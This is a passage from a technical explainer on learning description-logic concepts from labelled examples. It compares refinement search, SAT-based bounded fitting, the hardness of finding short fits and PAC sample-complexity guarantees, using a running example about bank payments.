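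Every concept of length 4 or less that covers both positive examples also covers both negatives. The surviving candidates therefore all have accuracy 0.50, and their scores differ only by the penalty, so the program works through them in order of length. It rejects concepts that miss a positive example, such as ∃pays.Personal, which misses a1 despite its accuracy of 0.75.

At length 5, ∃pays.⊤ yields two better candidates. ∃pays.∃pays.⊤ excludes a3, because a3's payee, b2, pays nobody. ∃pays.∀pays.Criminal keeps a3, because a condition on all of b2's payees is vacuously true, but it excludes a4. Both score 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.795, far above every other candidate, so the program expands them next. The ∀ candidate leads to no solution at this length. Replacing ⊤ with Criminal in ∃pays.∃pays.⊤ gives a concept that fits the examples, and the search stops.

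The program could have found the other shortest fit, ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal, first. Just before it generates concepts of length 5, ⊤ and ∃pays.⊤ are tied with a score of 0.42. If it expands ⊤ first, it finds ∀pays.∃pays.⊤ and then ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal. The order in which the program happens to store its candidates may therefore determine whether the bank gets this rule, which is also true of every account with no payments.

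Lehmann and Hitzler prove that the search finds a fitting ALC concept whenever one exists. The proof depends on the penalty, which lowers a candidate's score with each expansion and so prevents the program from staying in one branch forever when another contains a solution. If no fit exists, the search continues until someone stops it, although a bisimulation test could have shown beforehand that there was none.

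The search found a shortest fit here, but Lehmann and Hitzler say in *A Refinement Operator Based Learning Algorithm for the ALC Description Logic* that they cannot guarantee this for an earlier version. Under the later score's weights, with four examples, correcting one mistake raises a candidate's score by 0.375, including the bonus for improvement. That offsets the penalty for 18 further expansions, so the program may find a long solution on a promising branch before it returns to a branch with a short one. Bounded fitting avoids this by ruling out all concepts of one size before moving to the next.

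The penalty matters more when there are more examples. With 1,000 examples, one further expansion lowers the score as much as 20 mistakes do, ignoring the bonus. The search becomes much slower as the user permits fewer errors. When Lehmann and Hitzler lowered the permitted error from 40% to 28% on a dataset about chemicals that cause cancer, the average running time rose from 0.6 seconds to 53 minutes, and the average length of the learned concept rose from about 5 to 30.

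CELOE, a later learner in DL-Learner, favours short concepts more strongly. Lehmann, Auer and colleagues designed it to suggest definitions to people who build ontologies (*Class expression learning for ontology engineering*, 2011). In a comment in the source code for its scoring rule, *OEHeuristicRuntime*, Lehmann warns that the preference for short concepts probably makes it less suitable for learning complex descriptions.

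### Learning the exceptions separately

Rules with exceptions are one kind of complex description. Suppose the bank has another account, a6, which has the label Charity and pays b1, and the investigators mark it as negative. ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal no longer fits, because it is true of a6. Adding "and not Charity" would exclude a6, but the new concept has length 8, and a search for a single complete concept has to reach that length to find it. Early in the search, the program also discards Charity as too weak, because it is true of no positive example.

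*Parallel Symmetric Class Expression Learning* (Tran, Dietrich and colleagues, 2017) introduced SPaCEL, a learner that keeps such concepts. It collects two kinds of description from one search tree. A partial definition is true of at least one positive example and no negative ones. A counter-partial definition, such as Charity here, is true of at least one negative example and no positive ones.

Many candidates are true of examples of both kinds. For each such candidate C, the program checks whether the counter-partial definitions found so far account for all the negative examples that C is true of. If they do, it selects enough of them, D₁ to Dₖ, to cover those negatives and forms a new partial definition:

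C ⊓ ¬(D₁ ⊔ … ⊔ Dₖ).

In the example, the program can combine ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal with ¬Charity once it has found both pieces, the longer of which has length 5. When the partial definitions cover all the positive examples, the program removes the unnecessary ones and joins the rest with "or". Because the combination steps supply "not" and "or", the refinement operator can leave them out, which reduces the number of candidates at each step. Several processors can also refine different branches at the same time.

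The saving grows with the number of exceptions. If each of the four pieces in the target (D₁ ⊓ ¬N₁) ⊔ (D₂ ⊓ ¬N₂) has length 3, the whole concept has length 17, but SPaCEL only has to find pieces of length 3. It scores a candidate mainly by the fraction of negative examples the candidate excludes. Covering many positives adds only a small bonus, since other partial definitions can cover the rest.

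Tran and colleagues compared the learners on a family database where the task was to define "uncle". CELOE's search tree contained about 64,700 candidates on average and SPaCEL's contained 174, but SPaCEL's definition was longer. A single-concept search can produce "a man who has a sibling with children, or is married to someone who has a sibling with children", which has length 15. SPaCEL found "has a sibling with children and is not female" and "is married to someone who has a sibling with children and is not female". Together these have length 19, because "not female" appears twice. The program does not factor out shared conditions or replace "not female" with "male".

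Definitions also get longer because partial definitions overlap, and because the program attaches exceptions as soon as it can, before it has enough information to choose the shortest combination. In a smart-home dataset of normal and abnormal behaviour, this approach produced definitions averaging 67 in length. Waiting until the end of the search to combine the pieces reduced the average to 20. One result was a readable rule with an exception: the activity lasts between 4.5 and 19.5 units of time, unless it lasts at least 15.5 and starts in winter. ParCEL, a related learner that combines partial definitions but does not learn exceptions separately, needed four clauses with a total length of 51 for the same data. Learning exceptions can therefore shorten a definition when the alternative is a list of cases.

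A program that waits for one side's description to be complete before combining pieces may never start combining. Tran and colleagues give an example in which birds fly except penguins, and mammals do not fly except bats. Describing the animals that fly requires "bird and not penguin", and describing the others requires "mammal and not bat". The operator cannot produce "not" by itself, so neither description is ever complete. The version they chose for their main comparison combines pieces immediately. On the largest version of a bus-timetable dataset they built to demonstrate the method, it classified 99.7% of unseen cases correctly, but its definitions had an average length of about 3,700 symbols. CELOE returned a concept of length 2 when its time ran out, and that concept was right in only 11% of cases. The timetable has many special cases, so an accurate description may have to be long,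 but nobody could take in a definition of that length in one reading.

### Evolutionary, tree and neural learners

Other learners generate candidates differently. EvoLearner uses an evolutionary algorithm. Lehmann and Hitzler tested earlier learners of this type, which kept a population of 500 concepts for 50 generations and produced new ones by exchanging parts between concepts and making random changes. TDL uses decision trees. In an earlier tree-based method that Tran and colleagues describe, each node contains a concept, and an object takes one branch or the other depending on whether it satisfies that concept. *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) describes two learners that use neural networks. DRILL searches for concepts using reinforcement learning, while NCES produces a concept directly with a set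 transformer, a neural network that takes a set as its input. Funk and colleagues left both out of their comparison because they need a separate round of training before they can work on a new problem, which makes it hard to compare them fairly with learners that start from the examples alone.

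## How is the shortest fitting concept found?

Unlike the learners described so far, bounded fitting guarantees that its result is as short as possible. It searches for a fitting concept of size 1, then size 2, then size 3, and so on, and returns the first one it finds. It is based on bounded model checking, in which engineers look for faults in a design by examining runs of limited length and gradually raising the limit. Ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to description logics in *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts*.

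If some concept fits the examples, the search will find one, because the data contain finitely many names and so there are only finitely many concepts of each size. The search tries shorter concepts first, so the concept it returns is a shortest fit. For the bank's four examples, it rejects all 20 concepts of sizes 1 and 2 and then returns either ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal or ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal. These two are equally short, so the guarantee of a shortest fit does not decide between them.

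Trying the concepts one by one soon becomes impractical. The bank's vocabulary has only three concept names and one role, and the number of syntax trees grows like this:

| Size | Concepts of exactly that size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 95 |
| 4 | 585 |
| 6 | 29,715 |
| 8 | 1,736,085 |
| 10 | 110,253,015 |

If no concept fits, the search never ends. For ALC, this is easy to avoid by running the bisimulation test first. Another remedy is to stop at a size limit chosen so that if any concept fits, one within the limit does. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings*, derive such a limit for a wide range of logics. Suppose a fitting concept contains two different subconcepts that are true of exactly the same objects. Replacing the larger with the smaller doesn't change which objects satisfy the whole concept. After enough replacements,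 every distinct subconcept is true of a different set of objects. A database of n objects has 2ⁿ such sets, so if any concept fits, one with at most 2ⁿ distinct subconcepts does. For the bank that limit is 1,024, and the table shows that a search would fall far short of it. Ten Cate and colleagues consider such limits mainly of theoretical interest, and suggest running a test for the existence of a fit alongside the search.

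The same argument suggests listing sets of objects instead of formulas. The bank's 20 concepts of sizes 1 and 2 define only 16 different sets, since, for example, ¬⊤ and ∃pays.⊥ are both true of nothing. A program that keeps one concept for each set never has to keep more than 1,024 concepts. Bordais and Neider show that this search takes exponential time in the number of objects, whereas listing formulas can take doubly exponential time. That is a large improvement in theory, but the 148 objects in the Lymphography benchmark have about 10⁴⁴ subsets.

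### Why a short fit is hard to find

At each stage, bounded fitting has to solve size-restricted fitting, the problem of deciding, given labelled examples and a number k, whether some concept of size at most k fits the examples. In the 2025 paper, Funk and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete for ALC and for every fragment of it that has "some" or "all".

One half of the proof is short. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Here the certificate is the concept itself. A program can guess a concept of size at most k and evaluate it on every example, working from the inside out. (The input gives k in unary, as a row of k strokes, so the concept is not much longer than the input.)

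The other half shows that the problem is NP-hard by translating Hitting Set, a known NP-hard problem, into it. Hitting Set is the problem of deciding whether some set H of at most k numbers shares a member with each of several given sets. In the paper's example, the given sets are {1,3} and {2,4}, and k = 2. One solution is H = {1,2}. A single number is not enough, because the two sets have no member in common.

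The translation turns each set into a path of four steps along a role r, ending at an object with the label A. Step i also has a detour exactly when i is not in the set. A detour consists of two links along a second role s and leads to the same object as the direct step. An extra path, for the empty set, has a detour at every step.

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Linked from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
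| Empty set | detour | detour | detour | detour | a |
| {1,3} | direct only | detour | direct only | detour | a and b |
| {2,4} | detour | direct only | detour | direct only | a and b |

The object a is the only positive example and b is the only negative one. Both have r-links to the starts of the paths in the last column. If an object on a path or detour lacks an r-successor or an s-successor, the construction links it to a sink, an object without the label A that links only to itself.

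A concept can now describe a route. The hitting set {1,2} gives the route that takes the detour at steps 1 and 2 and the direct link at steps 3 and 4:

∃r.∃s.∃s.∃s.∃s.∃r.∃r.A

The first ∃r leads from the example to the start of a path. The concept is true of a because the empty-set path has all the detours. It is false of b because the route it describes fails on both of b's paths. On the path for {1,3}, step 1 has no detour, so the first s-link leads to the sink, and nothing beyond the sink has the label A. On the path for {2,4}, the same thing happens at step 2.

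By contrast, H = {1,3} misses the set {2,4}. Its concept is ∃r.∃s.∃s.∃r.∃s.∃s.∃r.A. The path for {2,4} has detours at exactly steps 1 and 3, so following the concept's roles along that path leads to A. The concept is therefore true of b as well and doesn't fit.

The fitting concept has size 8. In general, a route over n steps needs one node for the first ∃r, one for A, one for each direct step and two for each detour, for a total of n + |H| + 2. A hitting set with at most k members therefore gives a fitting concept of size at most n + k + 2.

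The proof also has to show that no other kind of ALC concept can be shorter. Take a smallest fitting concept. If it had the form C ⊔ D, at least one part would be true of a and both would be false of b, so the part true of a would be a smaller fit. If it had the form C ⊓ D, both parts would be true of a and at least one would be false of b, the only negative example, so the part false of b would be a smaller fit. The concept cannot start with ∀r, because every r-successor of b is also an r-successor of a, so anything true of all of a's r-successors is true of all of b's. That leaves concepts starting with ∃r. Beyond a and b, every object has exactly one r-successor and one s-successor, so "some" and "all" mean the same thing there. Funk and colleagues then show how to remove any remaining "and", "or" and "not" without making the concept longer.

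The only remaining possibility is a route ending in A. It must get through the empty-set path, since that is the only path that a has and b lacks, and with eight nodes it can take at most two detours. The steps where it takes these detours form a hitting set. If they missed one of the sets, the route would also get through that set's path, and b would satisfy the concept.

A fast method for size-restricted fitting would therefore give a fast method for Hitting Set. Surprisingly, the proof needs only one positive example, one negative example, two role names and one concept name. An earlier proof for EL needed a number of positive examples that grows with the problem, as Funk, Jung and Voellmer note in *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC (Extended Abstract)*. With only two examples, partition refinement can quickly decide whether any ALC concept fits, and can construct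 one if so. The difficulty therefore comes from requiring the concept to be short, and labelling only a few accounts does not avoid it.

Counting and inverse roles do not help either. In the 2026 paper, Funk and colleagues adapt the proof to ALCQI(f) by replacing each object with a group of copies whose number exceeds the size limit. They count a number n in a concept as n symbols, so a concept within the limit cannot contain a number larger than the group size. "At least n" therefore means the same as "some" on these data.

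### Handing the search to a SAT solver

These are worst-case results, and many real instances are easier. Any problem in NP can be translated into SAT, the satisfiability problem from the earlier hardness proof, and researchers have spent decades improving programs that solve it. ALC-SAT, the system from the 2025 paper, writes one formula for each size k and passes it to the solver Glucose. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when a fitting concept of that size exists, and ALC-SAT can read the concept off the assignment.

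The formula uses these variables:

- x(i,v) is true if node i of the syntax tree has the label v, such as Criminal, ⊓ or ∃pays.
- y₁(i,j) is true if node i has a single child, node j.
- y₂(i,j) is true if node i has two children, nodes j and j+1.
- z(i,a) is true if the object a satisfies the concept that starts at node i.

Node 1 is the root, and children have higher numbers than their parents. Some of the clauses make sure that the labels and edges form a proper syntax tree. For instance, a node with a concept name as its label has no children, and a node with the label ⊓ has two:

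x(i,⊓) → y₂(i,i+1) ∨ y₂(i,i+2) ∨ …

Other clauses evaluate the concept on the database. For the bank, they include

x(i,Criminal) → z(i,c1)

x(i,Criminal) → ¬z(i,d)

x(i,⊓) ∧ y₂(i,j) → (z(i,a1) ↔ (z(j,a1) ∧ z(j+1,a1)))

x(i,∃pays) ∧ y₁(i,j) ∧ z(i,a1) → z(j,b1).

The last clause has only b1 on the right because b1 is a1's only payee. For an account with several payees, the right-hand side joins them with "or", and for an account with none it is false. Further clauses cover the opposite direction, so that if b1 satisfies the concept at node j, a1 satisfies the one at node i. The clauses z(1,a1), z(1,a2), ¬z(1,a3) and ¬z(1,a4) require the whole concept to fit the examples.

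For k = 1 and k = 2, the solver reports that no assignment works. Each report rules out all concepts of that size together, without the program having to list them. For k = 3, one satisfying assignment is this:

| Node | Label | Child | Objects for which z is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∃pays | node 2 | a1, a2 |
| 2 | ∃pays | node 3 | b1, p1 |
| 3 | Criminal | none | c1 |

The clauses also let the solver reject a bad choice without trying the rest of the tree. If node 3 had the label ⊤, then d would satisfy it, so b3 would satisfy node 2 and the negative example a4 would satisfy node 1, which the clauses forbid.

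The number of clauses grows linearly with the size of the database and the number of names, and cubically with k. This keeps the formula manageable, although the solving time may grow much faster than the formula's length.

SPELL, the earlier system that ten Cate and colleagues built for EL, measures concepts differently. It limits only the number of "some" restrictions and allows any number of concept names. The concept ∃r.(A₁ ⊓ … ⊓ A₁₀) has 20 nodes in its syntax tree but only one restriction, so SPELL considers it very early. SPELL returns a concept with as few restrictions as possible, which may not have the fewest nodes. A concept within the restriction limit can only reach objects up to a certain number of links from the examples, so SPELL can ignore objects farther away.

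### Smaller formulas and fewer duplicates

On real data, most of the formula may go on stating which objects have which labels. ALC-SAT needs one clause for every combination of node, object and concept name. The Carcinogenesis dataset has 19,221 objects and 133 concept names, so at size 4 that is

4 × 19,221 × 133 = 10,225,572 clauses.

Most of them repeat the same information, because many objects have exactly the same labels. Funk and colleagues call the set of an object's concept names its type, and Carcinogenesis has only 105 types. The improved system, ALC-SAT⁺, adds a variable for each node and type, which is true if the node's label is a name belonging to that type. It then needs clauses linking each type to the 133 names, and just two clauses linking each object to its type:

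4 × 105 × 133 + 4 × 19,221 × 2 = 209,628 clauses.

That is about a fiftieth of the original number, though both figures exclude the clauses for the tree and for the other constructors. The reduction depends on having many names and few types. The bank has four types (Business, Personal, Criminal and no label) and only three names, so at size 3 the new encoding would need 96 clauses, compared with 90 for the old one.

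A second improvement deals with duplicate syntax trees. The syntax tree of ∃r.A ⊓ ∀s.B has five nodes. The root is node 1, its two children are nodes 2 and 3, and the names A and B are at nodes 4 and 5. Either half of the concept can come first, and either name can be at node 4, so four assignments represent the same concept. Duplicates matter most at sizes where no concept fits, because the solver may have to refute every arrangement separately before trying the next size.

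ALC-SAT⁺ therefore lists the possible shapes of a tree with k nodes, counting mirror images as one, and allows only one numbering of the nodes for each shape. There are 46 such shapes with eight nodes and 207 with ten. Since the number grows exponentially, the system lists shapes only up to ten nodes and uses them as the top part of any larger tree. It also forbids some wasteful patterns, such as a double negation or ⊤ directly below "and". Some duplicates remain, because A ⊓ B and B ⊓ A have the same shape. Removing them all would take so many extra clauses that solving would probably be no faster.

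ALC-SAT⁺ found a fitting concept about twice as fast as ALC-SAT on 25 problems about the languages people speak, taken from the YAGO knowledge base. Funk and colleagues suspect that the type encoding accounts for most of the speedup, since these problems involve many concept names.

### When no concept fits perfectly

ALC-SAT⁺ has a second mode for data with labelling errors, where a perfect fit may be very long or not exist. It keeps track of m, the largest number of examples that any concept found so far classifies correctly. At each size, it uses the solver to search for a concept that classifies more than m examples correctly. If there is one, it raises m and searches again; if not, it moves on to the next size. The user can interrupt the program at any time and take the best concept found so far, which makes it an anytime algorithm.

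Raising m only adds clauses to the formula, so the solver can reuse its earlier results, but raising k requires a new formula.

The bank example illustrates this when we add the account a5, which no ALC concept can tell apart from a1. Suppose a1 and a2 are positive and a3, a4 and a5 are negative. At size 1, the best concepts are true of none of the five accounts, so they get only the three negatives right. At size 2, ∃pays.Personal is true of a2 only and gets four right. This is the maximum for ALC, because any ALC concept must get either a1 or a5 wrong. ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal also gets four right, but it has size 3, so the program would not return it. The one extra label has changed the result from "pays some account that pays a criminal" to "pays a personal account".

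The program doesn't compute the maximum, which is four, so it would keep searching until it ran out of time. If it computed the bisimulation groups first, it would have that maximum and could stop at size 2.

### Adding inverse roles, counting and numbers

The 2026 system searches for concepts in ALCQI(f), and some of the extra constructors are harder to handle than others. Inverse roles cause almost no difficulty, because the program can add the reversed facts to the database and then run bounded fitting as before.

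Counting is harder, because infinitely many concepts have the same shape, such as (≥ 2 pays.Business) and (≥ 3 pays.Business). If the numbers didn't add to a concept's length, a single stage would never end. Funk and colleagues therefore allow numbers only up to a limit g(k) at stage k, where the user chooses how fast g grows. If g grows at least in proportion to k, the search still finds a fit whenever one exists. If g grows too fast, the search loses its guarantee about new cases.

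In the formula, (≥ n r) and (≤ n r) become additional node labels. If node i has the label (≥ n r) and an object satisfies the node, at least n of the object's r-successors must satisfy the child node. Propositional logic has no built-in way to count, so the program adds variables that encode a running total over the successors. The number of additional clauses grows with the square of g(k).

This changes what "shortest" means. Suppose g(k) = k. The concept (≥ 9 pays.⊤) has only two nodes, but the search doesn't reach it until stage 9. If a concept with five nodes and small numbers also fits, the search returns that one at stage 5. Large numbers therefore count as complexity, which seems reasonable. But someone who only counts nodes could find a shorter fit than the program did.

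For numeric features, creating a concept name for every threshold in the data can add hundreds of names and generally loses the guarantee about new cases. The program instead starts with a few thresholds that divide the values into equal intervals, and adds more as k increases. Funk and colleagues tested the effect by fixing the number of thresholds and searching for concepts up to size 8. The table gives the share of training examples classified correctly and the running time.

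| Thresholds | Mammographic | Suramin | Mutagenesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79%, 5.6 s | 82%, 9.7 s | 88%, 13 s |
| 5 | 84%, 24.2 s | 82%, 14.2 s | 100%, 2 s |
| 20 | 84%, 15.8 s | 88%, 16.9 s | 100%, 0.3 s |
| 1,000 | 84%, 47.9 s | 94%, 16.9 s | 100%, 0.6 s |

More thresholds usually mean a larger formula and a longer search. On Mutagenesis, however, they made the search faster, because they made a perfect fit possible and the program could stop when it found one. On Mammographic, the search time goes up and down as thresholds are added. Funk and colleagues say that small changes to a formula can affect the solver's running time unpredictably.

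### Merging objects and using several processors

When the 2026 system merges bisimilar objects, it can keep one object for each group in ALC, but with counting it may need to keep several. In the enlarged bank, b1 and b4 are bisimilar even with counting, since both are Business accounts whose only payment goes to c1. But a5 pays both of them, so merging them would make a5 look like an account with a single payee. For each group, the program therefore keeps as many objects as the largest number of successors that any one object has in that group. Here that number is two, so the program removes neither b1 nor b4.

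The next table gives the times for a search up to size 8, without and with merging. The number of objects left after merging is in brackets.

| Language | Mammographic (975 objects) | Hepatitis (6,812 objects) | Lymphography (148 objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALC | 10 s → 5.8 s (94) | 36.9 s → 1.6 s (9) | 18.9 s → 19 s (148) |
| ALC with features | 17 s → 9.2 s (364) | 936 s → 502 s (3,720) | 19.8 s → 19.5 s (148) |
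| ALC with features and counting | 19.4 s → 10.5 s (364) | 3,669 s → 2,817 s (5,253) | 19.3 s → 19.3 s (148) |
| The same with inverse roles | 60.9 s → 40.7 s (975) | 9,063 s → 9,124 s (6,812) | 18.8 s → 18.7 s (148) |

Merging makes the search 23 times faster on Hepatitis in plain ALC. The gain shrinks as the language becomes richer, because more objects can be distinguished in a richer language. Once inverse roles are included, no two Hepatitis objects are interchangeable, and the search takes about two and a half hours with or without merging. On Lymphography, where no objects merge, trying to merge them adds almost no time. The only unexpected result is on Mammographic with inverse roles, where the time fell by a third although the number of objects stayed the same. This may be random variation in the solver's running time, since each figure is an average of only three runs.

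In the Hepatitis column, the choice of language affects search time far more than merging does. The slowest search takes over 5,000 times as long as the fastest, on the same data with the same size limit. A user who doesn't need inverse roles or counting has a good reason to switch them off.

The system can also divide the work among several processor threads. It lists the possible tree shapes outside the solver and gives each thread a share of them, so no two threads search the same part of the space.

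| Threads | Mammographic | Carcinogenesis | Lymphography |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 s | 341.5 s | 51.8 s |
| 2 | 11.2 s | 173 s | 30.8 s |
| 4 | 6.8 s | 113.3 s | 21.5 s |
| 8 | 5.8 s | 99.6 s | 19.6 s |

Two threads nearly halve the time on the first two datasets, but going from four to eight gives little further speedup. One likely reason is that a stage without a fit ends only when the slowest thread has finished its share.

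### Bounded fitting against refinement

Whether bounded fitting is faster than a refinement search depends on the shape of the concept. Ten Cate and colleagues compared SPELL with ELTL, DL-Learner's program for EL, on a part of YAGO with 12 million facts about films and famous people. SPELL was about 30 times faster. The running time depended strongly on the size of the target concept and much less on the number of labelled examples. SPELL took less than a second on each of six further problems about universities. ELTL took between 28 seconds and almost ten minutes on four of them and reached the one-hour time limit on the other two.

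They also designed two families of problems to expose the weaknesses of each method. In one, the target concept was a path with k repetitions of ∃r, ∃r.∃r.….⊤. In the other, it was a single restriction with k concept names, ∃r.(A₁ ⊓ … ⊓ Aₖ). Each problem had one positive example, one negative example and a ten-minute time limit.

| k | Path: ELTL | Path: SPELL | Names: ELTL | Names: SPELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
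| 6 | 1 s | under 1 s | 2 s | under 1 s |
| 8 | 1 s | under 1 s | 20 s | under 1 s |
| 10 | 1 s | under 1 s | no result | under 1 s |
| 12 | 1 s | 26 s | no result | under 1 s |
| 16 | 1 s | 68 s | no result | under 1 s |
| 18 | 1 s | no result | no result | under 1 s |

A refinement search reaches the path easily, in k steps, because each smallest step down from ⊤ adds one more link. SPELL must first show that no concept with fewer restrictions fits. For the other family, refinement needs 2ᵏ smallest steps to get from ⊤ to the target, while SPELL needs only one restriction. Refinement does much worse when the same names are one link further away, in ∃r.∃r.(A₁ ⊓ … ⊓ Aₖ). ELTL then took 394 seconds with six names and found nothing within the limit with eight.

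The bank's rule is a short path, so either method would find it at once. A rule about money passing through 18 accounts in a row would be harder to find, at least for SPELL.

For full ALC, Funk and colleagues compared ALC-SAT⁺ with CELOE, EvoLearner and SPaCEL on 45 problems about family relations. They wrote the target concepts by hand, which guaranteed that each problem had a fit of reasonable size. ALC-SAT⁺ found fits faster than CELOE and EvoLearner. SPaCEL solved more problems than ALC-SAT⁺ under short time limits, but it could not solve five of them. ALC-SAT⁺ eventually solved all 45, though it took longer on some.

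## How well do learned concepts work on new cases?

A concept can fit every example and still be wrong about many other cases. For example, ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal and ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal both fit the investigators' four examples but give opposite classifications for the three accounts that pay nobody, so at least one of them is wrong about some of these accounts.

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is the usual way to make this precise. It assumes that examples and new cases come at random from the same unknown probability distribution, and that an unknown target concept determines their labels. The error of a learned concept is the probability that its label for a random example differs from the target's. If all ten accounts are equally likely and the target is the concept with "some", the concept with "all" has an error of 3/10.

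Random examples would soon rule out the wrong concept. Each draw has a 30% chance of producing an account on which the two concepts disagree, so the chance that the wrong one still fits after ten draws is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Both concepts fit the four examples because those examples were not a random sample and included no account without payments.

### How many examples are enough?

The same reasoning works for many concepts at once. Let H be the set of concepts a learner might return, and suppose the learner always returns one that fits all its examples. Let ε be the largest tolerable error and δ the largest tolerable probability of failure. A concept is bad if its error is greater than ε.

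- A bad concept classifies one random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore fits m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
- H contains at most |H| bad concepts, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
- This is at most δ if m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the learner has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a concept with error at most ε. This holds for any distribution, any number of accounts in the bank, and any way of choosing among the concepts that fit the examples.

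For the running example, we need to count concepts. A node in a syntax tree can have ten labels: the three concept names, ⊤, ⊥, ¬, ⊓, ⊔, ∃pays and ∀pays. If we write every connective in front of its parts, a concept of size k becomes a string of k labels, and no two concepts give the same string. There are therefore at most 10ᵏ concepts of size k. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives these figures:

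| Largest possible size | Upper limit on the number of concepts | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,110 | 101 |
| 10 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 262 |
| 5,000 | about 1.1 × 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | about 115,160 |

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of concepts, so each extra node adds about 23 examples. These figures are somewhat too high because they count every string of labels, and most strings are not concepts. Only 115 concepts have size 3 or less, for which 78 examples are enough, and an exact count for size 10 gives 217 examples. Either way, the investigators' four examples are far too few for any guarantee.

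The bound also shows why a concept's length matters even if nobody reads it. A learner that may return concepts of 5,000 nodes has so many to choose from that one can easily fit a few hundred examples by luck.

Bounded fitting limits H without requiring a size limit in advance. If the target has size s, the search returns a concept of size at most s, so H contains only concepts up to that size. The user usually doesn't know s, but can still get a guarantee from the size of the returned concept. One way is to allow a failure probability of δ/(k(k+1)) for concepts of size k, since these probabilities add up to δ over all sizes. The guarantee then requires 124 examples for a learned concept of size 3, compared with 101 if the size limit were known in advance, and 308 for one of size 10, compared with 262.

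### Occam algorithms

Counting the concepts in H doesn't work when H is infinite, as it can be when concepts contain numbers. The general theory instead uses the VC-dimension of H, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of examples that H can shatter, meaning that for every way of labelling those examples, some concept in H fits the labels.

ALC without a size limit shatters the bank's ten accounts, meaning that every possible labelling of them fits some concept, because no two of the accounts are bisimilar. The 115 concepts of size 3 or less cannot shatter any seven accounts, because seven accounts have 128 possible labellings.

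An Occam algorithm is a learner whose possible outputs have a small VC-dimension compared with the number of examples. Suppose the learner receives m examples, some concept of size s fits them, and the signature Σ contains |Σ| concept and role names. The set of concepts it might return must then have a VC-dimension of at most p(s, |Σ|) · mᵅ, where p is a polynomial and α is less than 1, so the bound grows more slowly than the number of examples. Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved in the 1980s that every Occam algorithm has a PAC guarantee.

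Ten Cate and colleagues use this result to prove their theorem about bounded fitting. Whatever description logic it searches, the number of examples it needs is at most proportional to

(1/ε) · log(1/ε) · log(1/δ) · log|Σ| · s.

The proof uses a counting argument like the one above. There are at most (|Σ| + c)ˢ concepts of size up to s, where the constant c accounts for the connectives. A set of N concepts has VC-dimension at most log₂N.

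A learner is sample-efficient if the number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of names, the size of the target and the size of the examples. Bounded fitting meets this condition. It still does if it doubles the size limit at each stage, and its result is then less than twice as long as necessary. It can also measure size by the number of "some" restrictions, as SPELL does for EL. Each node may then carry any set of concept names, so the bound on the number of examples grows with |Σ| instead of log|Σ|.

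These are worst-case figures, and real problems may need fewer examples. Ten Cate and colleagues tested SPELL and the refinement learner ELTL on YAGO data, using 5 to 75 training examples. With 5 examples, the median accuracy on unseen cases was 80% for SPELL and 77% for ELTL. With 40 examples, it was 97% and 96%, and with 75, both reached 98%. ELTL's results surprised the researchers because nobody has proved a guarantee for it. They suggest that ELTL's preference for short concepts may make it an Occam algorithm too.

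### Why the shallowest fit can be wrong half the time

Instead of the smallest fitting concept, a learner might reasonably return the shallowest, meaning the one with the fewest nested quantifiers. Funk and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that a learner with this preference is not sample-efficient in any fragment of ALC that has "some" or "all" together with "and" or "or".

Their proof for fragments with "some" and "or" uses three roles, r, s and t. Take a number n and consider every word of n letters made from r and s. Each word gives two examples. Both have a path whose links spell the word, and both have a separate path of t-links. In the positive example the t-path has n + 1 links, and in the negative example it has n. The target is ∃t.∃t.….⊤ with n + 1 repetitions, "has a t-path of length n + 1". (As printed, the proof gives the negative examples no t-path, and ∃t.⊤ would then be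 a very shallow fit. Adding one of length n closes this gap.)

For n = 2 there are eight examples:

| Word | Paths in the positive example | Paths in the negative example |
|---|---|---|
| rr | rr and ttt | rr and tt |
| rs | rs and ttt | rs and tt |
| sr | sr and ttt | sr and tt |
| ss | ss and ttt | ss and tt |

Suppose the sample contains the positive examples for rs and sr and the negative examples for rr and ss. The concept

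∃r.∃s.⊤ ⊔ ∃s.∃r.⊤

fits all four. It has depth 2, while the target has depth 3, so the learner will not return the target. But a concept of depth 2 cannot detect the third t-link, which is the only difference between the two examples for a word. It gives both the same answer and is therefore wrong about one of them. Whichever concept of depth 2 the learner picks, it is wrong about half of all the examples.

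This works for any n, as long as the sample does not contain both examples for the same word. The learner can then list the words of the positive examples it has seen. There are 2ⁿ words, so for large n a moderate-sized sample is unlikely to contain both examples for any word.

With n = 20, for instance, the target has only 22 nodes. The counting bound for its 11 node labels shows that 559 examples are enough for bounded fitting to reach an error of at most 10% with 95% probability. The chance that these 559 examples include both examples for at least one word is below 8%. If they don't, a learner that prefers shallow concepts has an error of 50%, the same as guessing. Its concept is shallow but very long, with a separate clause for nearly every positive example.

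### Most specific and most general fits

Another natural choice is the most specific fit, which includes every condition that the positive examples share. In EL, the product construction produces this fit. Its drawback is that it also includes any conditions the examples share by accident.

Ten Cate and colleagues construct examples that contain many such accidents. In the bank's terms, the target is Personal, and every example is a Personal account from which two chains of four payments start. Each example corresponds to a set of two positions from 1 to 4, with one chain for each position. Every account on a chain is Personal except the one at that chain's position. The example for {1,2} has one chain with Personal accounts at positions 2, 3 and 4, and another with Personal accounts at 1, 3 and 4.

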